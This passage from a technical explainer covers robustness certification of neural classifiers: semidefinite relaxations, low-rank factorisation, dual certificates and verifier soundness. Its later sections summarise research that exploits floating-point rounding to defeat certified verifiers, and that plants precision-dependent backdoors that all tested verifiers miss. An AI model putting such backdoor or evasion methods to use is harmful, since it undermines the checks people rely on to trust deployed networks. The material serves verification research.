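The two-input network shows what the products add. Write z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. In the box with ε = (0.5, 1), the triangle relaxation lets both of these be 1.5 in size at once, so their squares could add up to 4.5. But z1² + z2² always equals 2x1² + 2x2², which is at most 2.5 here. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the rival's logit is x1 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2. For a given sum of squares, |z1| + |z2| is largest when the two are equal, which gives

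v = 2 − ε1 − √(ε1² + ε2²).

This is exactly the optimum of the semidefinite relaxation. For ε = (0.5, 1) it is 0.382, compared with 0 for the triangle relaxation and a true worst margin of 0.5. The largest symmetric box the semidefinite relaxation can certify has half-widths of about (0.67, 1.15). Their product is 0.77, compared with 0.5 for the linear bound and 1 for the exact problem.

### Why standard solvers struggle

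The usual solvers for semidefinite programs are interior-point methods, which approach the optimum through matrices whose eigenvalues are all strictly positive. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) gives the running time of these methods as O(n⁶) and their memory use as O(n⁴) for n neurons. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16. A network with 10,000 neurons would need roughly 10 petabytes of memory.

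Splitting P into overlapping blocks, one for each pair of adjacent layers, makes the relaxation much faster to solve. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) compared several versions using the commercial interior-point solver MOSEK. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the undivided relaxation took 13.6 hours per image on average. A version with blocks took 15 minutes and certified 56 of 100 images. Their own version, which adds more constraints and handles all the rival classes in one solve, certified 71 images but took 84 minutes per image. The single solve saves more time when there are many classes. On a network with 100 classes, their version took 35 minutes per image, while the earlier block version took 20 hours on the one image they tried.

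Depth causes a separate difficulty. Interior-point methods rely on there being a feasible matrix with strictly positive eigenvalues. Ueda and colleagues searched for the feasible matrix with the largest minimum eigenvalue, using small MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer. That eigenvalue averaged about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for two layers and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for eight, and was zero up to numerical error from ten layers on. Even with 512-bit arithmetic, their solver finished 98 per cent of the eight-layer problems, 18 per cent of the ten-layer ones and none with sixteen layers. They expect first-order methods to suffer even more from this instability, so a less computationally demanding solver wouldn't necessarily fix it.

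### A thin factor in place of the matrix

The Burer–Monteiro factorisation writes P = UUᵀ, where U has as many rows as P but only r columns. Any matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, so the solver no longer has to enforce that constraint. With r = 10, U has about 10,000 entries for an MNIST classifier with 200 ReLUs, compared with nearly 500,000 distinct entries in P.

In the two-input network with ε = (0.5, 1), two columns are enough to represent the optimal P.

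| Quantity | Its row in U |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) |
| x1 | (0.5, 0) |
| x2 | (0, 1) |
| h1 | (0.809, 0.5) |
| h2 | (0.809, −0.5) |

The relaxation represents the product of two quantities as the dot product of their rows in U. The entry for 1 times x2, which stands for x2 itself, is therefore 0, while the entry for its square is 1, the maximum. No real input has both values, which accounts for the gap between 0.382 and 0.5. If U had a single column, its rows would be ordinary numbers and the problem would again be the exact one.

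If a semidefinite program with m equality constraints has an optimal solution, it has one whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m, which limits the number of columns needed in a low-rank factor (Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi, *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming*, 2019). In practice, large programs often have low-rank solutions, according to *New Understandings and Computation on Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Low-Rank Semidefinite Programming* (2025).

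The constraints are linear in P but quadratic in U, so the smaller problem is not convex. Burer and Monteiro solved it with the augmented Lagrangian method, using L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from past gradients, for the inner minimisation over U. Deng and colleagues write that this method was chosen because the problem has a smaller dimension and no eigenvalue condition, and they call the results unexpectedly good. Majumdar and colleagues report that the method tended to find the global minimum, much faster than interior-point solvers, though it was not guaranteed to find it. Burer and Monteiro later proved convergence for a modified version, but only if every inner minimisation ends at a local minimum, which is hard to check.

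A poor local minimum makes certification err on the unsafe side, because any U that meets the constraints has a margin at or above the relaxation's minimum. For example, the factor that describes the data point meets all the constraints and has a margin of 2, but this proves nothing about the rest of the box.

### From multipliers to a certificate

The proof has to come from the multipliers. Subtracting each constraint times its multiplier from the margin, as in an ordinary Lagrangian, leaves a constant plus a quadratic expression in the neurons' values, described by a matrix S. If S has no negative eigenvalues, the quadratic expression can't be negative, so the constant is a valid lower bound on the margin.

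For the two-input network with ε = (0.5, 1), the right multipliers are 0.894 for each ReLU equation, 1.447 for the limit x1² ≤ 0.25 and 0.447 for x2² ≤ 1. Subtracting these terms from the margin leaves 0.382 plus

(0.5 − x1)² + 0.224·(1.118 − 2h1 + x1 + x2)² + 0.224·(1.118 − 2h2 + x1 − x2)².

Squares are never negative, so the margin is at least 0.382 everywhere in the box, up to rounding. Anyone can check this by multiplying out the brackets, without knowing how the solver found the multipliers.

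Solvers return slightly inaccurate multipliers, so S usually has a small negative eigenvalue. Chiu and Zhang (2023) correct for this in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* by lowering the constant by γ·R², where −γ is the smallest eigenvalue of S and R² is an upper bound on the sum of P's diagonal entries. This gives a valid bound for any multipliers with the right signs, including those from an augmented Lagrangian solver that stopped early, but the bound is weak if the multipliers are poor.

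Chiu and Zhang themselves don't use an augmented Lagrangian solver. They pass the factorised problem to KNITRO, a general-purpose interior-point solver for non-convex problems, which works on U and never forms the large matrix. Their algorithm starts with two columns and proceeds as follows:

1. Solve the factorised problem and take the multipliers from the solver.
2. Compute the smallest eigenvalue of S. If it is close enough to zero, return the corrected bound.
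3. Otherwise add a column to U. The eigenvector that belongs to the negative eigenvalue gives a direction in the new column that lowers the margin, so the solver can leave the point where it was stuck.

They prove that the multipliers at a solution are unique if no ReLU is exactly at its bend. If U has enough columns and the solution is the global minimum, its multipliers can then be used to prove that it is. The theory can require on the order of √n columns, but ten were always enough in their experiments.

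The experiments used three MNIST networks from Salman and colleagues' study of the convex relaxation barrier, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The region was a ball containing all inputs within a given straight-line distance of the image. The table gives the number of images certified out of 1,000 and the average time per image. The low-rank method here uses the same limits on the hidden neurons as the triangle program.

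| Training and radius | Attack failed | Low-rank method | α,β-CROWN | Triangle program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
| Adversarial, 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| For certifiability, 1.5 | 505 | 391 (98 s) | 316 (64 s) | 23 (20 s) |
| Ordinary, 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156 s) | 124 (253 s) | 37 (19 s) |

On the adversarially trained network at radius 1.0, only 12 images remained undecided. Without the limits on the hidden neurons, the method was faster and nearly as good on that network, certifying 757 images at 28 seconds each. On the ordinarily trained network, however, it certified only 187. The comparison favours the semidefinite method because the region is a ball, which bound propagation first encloses in a box. With 784 pixels, the corners of that box are 28 times as far from the image as the surface of the ball.

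### Requiring every product to be non-negative

The remaining gap in the two-input network arises because the optimal matrix P above violates a sign constraint. Each ReLU has a positive part h and a negative part h − z, both nonnegative, so the product of any two such parts must also be nonnegative. In P, the product of the two negative parts is about −0.155.

The doubly non-negative relaxation adds this rule for every pair, which excludes that matrix, so its bound for this box is above 0.382. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) illustrate the improvement with the same two ReLUs in *(DNN)²*. They factorise the relaxation with only two columns and solve it with KNITRO, so their method isn't an augmented Lagrangian method either.

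The extra constraints make the certificate harder to find, because the multipliers are no longer unique. For example, the minimum of x subject to x ≥ 0 and x + x² ≥ 0 is at x = 0, where any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 1 satisfy the first-order conditions. The Lagrangian is then −λ2·x², which is bounded below only if λ2 = 0. A solver can therefore find the minimum but return multipliers, such as (0.5, 0.5), that don't prove it is optimal.

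Zhang and colleagues therefore search the multipliers that fit the solution for the set that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of S. The solution is the global minimum of the relaxation if this eigenvalue can be raised to zero and, under a mild condition, only if it can. The search is convex, but it is a semidefinite program as large as the original, and they solve it with an interior-point method. They suggest stopping as soon as they find any suitable set, and leave a faster search to future work.

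The test networks were tiny and had random weights. On 100 networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, the two-column solution matched the exact bound 95 per cent of the time. Across wider and deeper networks, it reached the relaxation's optimum in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, and that optimum was exact in all but two cases. The certificate search never certified a wrong solution, but it ran out of time on a correct one in 0.075 per cent of cases.

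The timings come from an artificial network with k layers of k neurons, all weights equal to 1, and an input region consisting of a single point. MOSEK was faster on the small versions, but its time grew roughly as the cube of the problem's size, and it ran out of memory at k = 11. The time for the factorised problem grew about linearly. This comparison gives little evidence of performance on trained networks with real input regions, and the certificate search would still face the memory limit.

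### Optimising the multipliers directly

Since any multipliers give a valid bound, a solver can drop P and U and adjust only the multipliers. Dathathri and colleagues did this with an ordinary Lagrangian, which has no quadratic penalty. Their bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix like S. They improve it by gradient steps, keeping the multipliers of the inequalities non-negative. The problem is convex, so it has no poor local optima, and every step gives a valid bound if the eigenvalue is computed accurately. However, the eigenvalue is not differentiable everywhere, and neither was the dual bound obtained by splitting the network into layers.

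The method finds the eigenvector iteratively by multiplying the matrix by vectors, without ever storing the matrix. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network, and memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. On a large convolutional network, approximating the eigenvector took 0.2 seconds per step, while computing it exactly took 5 minutes, so the method computes it exactly only for the final bound.

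The tests used boxes, with 500 images per network. The table gives the percentage of images certified as correctly classified. The convolutional networks have about 10,000 neurons (A) or 20,000 (B) and were not trained to be easy to certify.

| Network and half-width | Attack failed | Semidefinite | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A, 0.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, A, 2/255 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
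| CIFAR-10, B, 2/255 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |

Achieving these gains took up to three hours per image on a graphics processor. The gap between the certified and attack results is much wider for the larger CIFAR-10 network, and Dathathri and colleagues report that it kept growing with network size in preliminary tests.

They also certified 79.2 per cent of images on the adversarially trained MNIST network from Salman and colleagues, and they list 34.4 per cent for an exact solver. The 34.4 per cent figure is probably a mistake, because it matches the share that the solver left uncertified in Salman and colleagues' experiments. If so, the solver certified about 65.6 per cent, and the semidefinite method would still be ahead, but by much less than the table suggests.

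### Semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a small part of the semidefinite relaxation to a fast verifier. For a ball-shaped region, it keeps the linear function that bound propagation substitutes for a layer of ReLUs, but uses the semidefinite relaxation to derive a better constant term. This term has a closed-form expression with one adjustable parameter per layer, which the verifier tunes along with the slopes.

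If the inputs of the two-input network lie in a ball of radius ρ around the data point, then z1 and z2 lie in a ball of radius √2·ρ. Ordinary bound propagation gives each ReLU its own upper line and adds the two constants, so it bounds the rival's logit by x1 + √2·ρ. But z1 and z2 can't both reach their limits at once. The semidefinite constant is the square root of the sum of the two constants' squares, which lowers the bound to x1 + ρ. This bound certifies balls up to radius 1, the distance to the nearest tie, while ordinary propagation certifies only up to 0.83. For a layer of n ReLUs centred on zero, the semidefinite constant can be up to √n times smaller.

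The largest network tested was a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. At a radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5 per cent of 200 images, taking 73 seconds per image, and an attack failed on 72.5 per cent. Branch-and-bound verifiers certified at most 6 per cent and took nearly five minutes per image. But Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks so that their outputs change slowly with the input. A crude bound that multiplies the largest stretching factors of the layers already certified 47.5 per cent in about a second.

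SDP-CROWN's speed also comes with looser bounds. On the one small network where the low-rank method of Chiu and Zhang was fast enough to run, that method certified 53 per cent of images in about 18 minutes each, just short of the 54 per cent upper bound given by the attack. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5 per cent in 2.5 seconds. The improved constant is specific to balls, and the experiments don't cover the boxes that Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues search for. The formula does extend to ellipsoids, which can be wider in some directions than in others, so it could be used to search for large non-uniform regions of that shape.

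## When the output of the method is a proof

The certificate comes from a separate calculation on the solver's output, because the augmented Lagrangian method is an optimisation procedure and stopping it proves nothing by itself. The output is a box when the solver searches for a large region, and a list of multipliers when it bounds the margin over a fixed box.

### Checking a box

After a search, one recomputes v on the final box for every rival class. If the bound is valid and every v ≥ 0, the box is safe, even if its half-widths were guessed. In the two-input network, the box with half-widths (0.496, 0.992) passes with a linear bound of v = 0.016.

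The check can use a different bound from the search. The box from round two, (0.501, 1.002), fails the linear bound with v = −0.004, but its true worst margin is 0.497, so an exact verifier would certify it without the shrink step. Liu and colleagues' idea of searching with approximate bounds is safe for the same reason, provided that the last calculation uses a strict bound.

This proof doesn't use the search's multipliers. Round one ends with λ = −0.954, close to the correct value of −1, yet its box has v = −0.095. The multipliers can only give an upper limit on the size of a certified box. With λ = −1, the ordinary Lagrangian of the search is at least log 2. For any box with v ≥ 0, the term λv is zero or negative, so −log ε1 − log ε2 is at least log 2 and ε1·ε2 is at most ½. The box (0.5, 1) is therefore the largest that the linear bound can certify. In deeper networks this argument needs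 the global minimum of a non-convex function, which gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find.

### Checking multipliers

For a fixed box, the multipliers λ are the proof once someone evaluates the dual bound q(λ). Any multipliers give a valid lower bound, so one can stop the solver at any time, as Bunel and colleagues stress.

For the box (0.5, 1), the multipliers ½ and ½ give q = 0. These multipliers are the slopes of the two upper lines from the linear bound, and adding the lines gives the proof, h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1.5 ≤ 2.

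### Why the augmented value is not a bound

The quadratic penalty and the multiplier terms both vanish when the copies are equal, so the global minimum of the augmented Lagrangian is also a valid lower bound. At any other point, its value may be far too high to be one. For example, consider the box (0.5, 1) with λ = 0, ρ = 1, the input at (0, 0) and all hidden values at 0. The copies are equal and the rival's logit is 0, but the augmented Lagrangian is 2, four times the true worst margin of 0.5.

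| Quantity for the box (0.5, 1), with ρ = 1 | Value | Guaranteed lower bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian at λ = 0, all hidden values 0 | 2 | No |
| Augmented Lagrangian at λ = 0, global minimum | −0.25 | Yes |
| Dual bound at λ = 0 | −1 | Yes |
| Dual bound at λ = ½, after one exact update | 0 | Yes |

To use the augmented value, one would have to show how far the current point is from the global minimum. The Frank-Wolfe step in Bunel and colleagues' proximal solver makes this possible. The inner objective is convex, so its linear approximation at any point lies below it everywhere. Minimising that approximation over the separate parts gives the lower bound

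q(λ′) − (ρ/2)·‖zB − zA‖², where λ′ = λ + ρ·(zB − zA).

But q(λ′) is also a valid bound, is never lower than this expression, and requires the same calculation, so such a solver should drop the penalty and finish by evaluating the ordinary dual bound. At the point with all hidden values 0, λ′ is still 0, which gives a valid but useless bound of −1.

DeepSplit needs more care. To stop it early, Chen and colleagues suggest holding the multipliers fixed and running the inner minimisation to convergence. Their printed algorithm instead returns the output value at the current point once the disagreement and the movement of the copies fall below a tolerance, which was 10⁻⁴ absolute plus 10⁻³ relative in the main CIFAR-10 test. The returned value approximates the relaxation's optimum and can lie slightly above it, so it isn't yet a proof for an image whose margin is barely positive. One remedy would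 be to put DeepSplit's multipliers for the ReLU arguments into q, which accepts any numbers and has no inner loop.

### Which errors matter

A certificate's validity depends only on the final check, so poor optimisation makes the certificate weaker but can't make it false. In the fixed box, even λ = −1, which no working solver would return, gives a bound of −5, still below the true value of 0.5. A search that stops at a local optimum returns a smaller box than it might have, and mistakes in the code for gradients or step sizes have the same effect.

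That check includes the limits on the hidden neurons. In the example, both ReLU arguments range from −1.5 to 1.5. If a bug changed these limits to −0.5 and 0.5, the multipliers of ½ would give an invalid bound of 1, twice the true worst margin. A checker must therefore recompute the limits or check a proof of them. The constant missing from Liu and colleagues' printed Algorithm 1 could cause such an error.

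Established verifiers have had errors of this kind. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou marked every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proved, and no entrant had found a counterexample to contradict it. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the organisers later attributed the unsound result to a problem with an external solver in their report on the competition.

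Zhou and colleagues designed a test for such errors. They chose an input inside a region and trained a network to misclassify it by a small margin, while training the network adversarially to resist attacks elsewhere. They discarded every case in which a stronger attack found a counterexample, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier that certifies one of these regions as safe has a bug, and the test revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Kaulen and colleagues included a benchmark of this type in the 2025 competition, in which every property has a counterexample. Passing it is only weak evidence that a verifier is correct, since a bug may affect operations that the test networks don't use.

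### Rounding

Computers round the result of almost every arithmetic operation, which can turn a slightly negative v into zero. Under the linear bound, the largest uniform box for the two-input network has half-width γ = 2/3, where v = 2 − 3γ = 0. The nearest single-precision number to 2/3 is slightly too large, so the exact v for the stored box is about −6 × 10⁻⁸. If a program computes 3γ first, it rounds the result to 2, gets v = 0 and accepts the box. If it instead subtracts 2γ from 2 and then subtracts γ, it gets about −6 × 10⁻⁸ and rejects the box.

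The mistake is harmless here, because the true worst margin in that box is about 0.67. An exact verifier has no such slack. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this in the exact verifier MIPVerify. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, and found an input in the region with almost no margin. Then they repeatedly made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixels, keeping any that lowered the margin, until a standard PyTorch implementation misclassified it.

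*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* tested 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images on five implementations of the same networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, it found a counterexample inside a region that MIPVerify had certified. Of these, 32 came from one implementation, which used a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors.

CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so the looseness of its relaxation protected it. It loses that protection if an attacker can design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with two logits, one a constant 10⁻⁷ and the other a neuron that is always off in exact arithmetic. CROWN certified it, but rounding errors in the running network could switch the neuron on and change the classification.

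The constant δ could absorb rounding errors if it exceeded a proven bound on them. An arbitrary small δ is not enough, because multiplying all the logits by 10⁷ also multiplies the errors. Claiming a slightly smaller region than the verifier checked, such as a radius of 0.09999 instead of 0.1, gives no guarantee either.

A sounder remedy is directed rounding, in which the program rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, 3γ then rounds up to about 2.0000002, so v is negative and the box fails. Jia and Rinard note that some bound-propagation verifiers work this way but that most certification algorithms ignore rounding.

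Another remedy is to check the certificate in exact rational arithmetic, so that its validity doesn't depend on the solver's tolerances. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) defines such a check for linear relaxations. The certificate is a list of non-negative rational multipliers. The checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier, adds the results and confirms that the sum implies the claimed bound.

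A checker can also evaluate the dual bound q in exact arithmetic. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction, so the checker can use the solver's multipliers unchanged. This would be much slower than floating-point arithmetic on a graphics processor, but it has to be done only once.

Undefined results are a separate danger. Dividing 0 by 0 gives NaN ("not a number"), and v < 0 and v ≥ 0 are both false when v is NaN. If a programmer writes the shrink step as "shrink while v < 0", a NaN ends the loop and the program returns an unchecked box. Accepting a box only when v ≥ 0 is true avoids this. Jia and Rinard cite earlier work in which MIPVerify produced NaN on pruned networks.

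### The network that runs

Even an exact proof applies to the network as a mathematical function, while the deployed program rounds its results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that the two can differ completely if an attacker designs the network. Their simplest construction is a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right. In single precision, rounding removes the 1 and the result is 0, while double precision gives 1. They used such neurons to trigger hidden behaviour in an MNIST classifier, whose accuracy was 98.11 per cent at one precision and 0.11 per cent at the other.

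Other versions react to the order in which the hardware adds numbers. One version's accuracy on a graphics processor was 0.11 per cent when PyTorch classified images one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it classified them in batches of ten. All eight verifiers tested missed the precision trigger and the hardest of the three order triggers, though that order trigger did not fire in any environment tried.

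These are planted backdoors, which an honestly trained network is unlikely to contain. Jia and Rinard's results are a better guide to honestly trained networks, where failures occur mainly when the margin is almost zero. Someone who certifies a network from an untrusted supplier can't assume it was trained honestly. According to Szász and colleagues, interval propagation does cover the running network if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations, so the deployed network must always perform its operations in the same order. Jia and Rinard also suggest quantised networks, which restrict values to multiples of a fixed step so that both programs can round small errors away.

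### Machine-checked certificates

A proof assistant can reduce the amount of code a user has to trust. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, define neural networks inside Lean, a programming language whose small core program checks mathematical proofs. Outside solvers may compute bounds and slopes by any method, and Lean checks them against its own definition of the network. This addresses another kind of mismatch, in which converting a trained network to a verifier's file format changes details such as image padding.

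In one test, the checker certified 318 of 360 handwritten digit images at a half-width of 0.02, taking 0.03 milliseconds per image. The classifier got 349 of the images right. It was linear, so there were no ReLUs to relax. A harder test used 30 properties of fully connected MNIST networks. Bounds checked in Lean proved 6 of them, while an unchecked α-CROWN solver reported 13 as proved.

Even the 6 checked results depend on ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whose results Lean's core cannot verify. TorchLean also has an exact model of single-precision arithmetic, with proofs that the intervals it computes enclose the true values, but the model is slow. One stage of training a controller took about 1,212 seconds with it and 0.015 seconds in Python. The proofs do not cover code that runs on graphics processors.

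George and colleagues support certificates in the style of α,β-CROWN, which contain limits, linear bounds and tuned slopes. A checker for q would need the same limits and the multipliers, and it would only have to compute matrix products and compare triangle corners. Augmented Lagrangian solvers could therefore supply proofs to such a system without anyone having to verify the solvers.

Branch and bound also needs a proof that its cases cover the whole region, because a missed case could contain a counterexample. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes a proof about the partitioning code in the verifier VeRAPAk. The proof is written in Dafny, a language with automated proof checking. The paper contrasts this approach with a verified checker for Marabou, built in the reasoning system Imandra, which checks the proof from each run. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical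 System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) also uses Imandra, but it imports results from outside verifiers as axioms without such a check, so a verifier's error would become a false assumption. It leaves importing the proofs themselves to future work.

### What a reader should ask for

A published certificate should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the check. It should state the input scale along with the half-widths, since 0.1 is 5 per cent of the range if pixels run from −1 to 1 and 10 per cent if they run from 0 to 1. It should also give the value of δ, not just say that it is small and positive, and name the bound along with the limits on the hidden neurons or the method that produced them. Finally, it should include the deployed network's exact weights and describe the arithmetic that both the network and the checker use.

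For the two-input network, the records could look like this.

| Item | Box from a search | Bound on a fixed box |
|---|---|---|
| Box around (0, 0) | ε = (0.496, 0.992) | ε = (0.5, 1) |
| Input scale | x1 and x2 as the network receives them | The same |
| δ | 0 | 0 |
| Bound | Parallel lines | Dual bound with triangles, hidden limits ±1.5 |
| Evidence | v = 0.016 | λ = (½, ½), which gives q = 0 |
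| Arithmetic | Exact decimals | Exact fractions |
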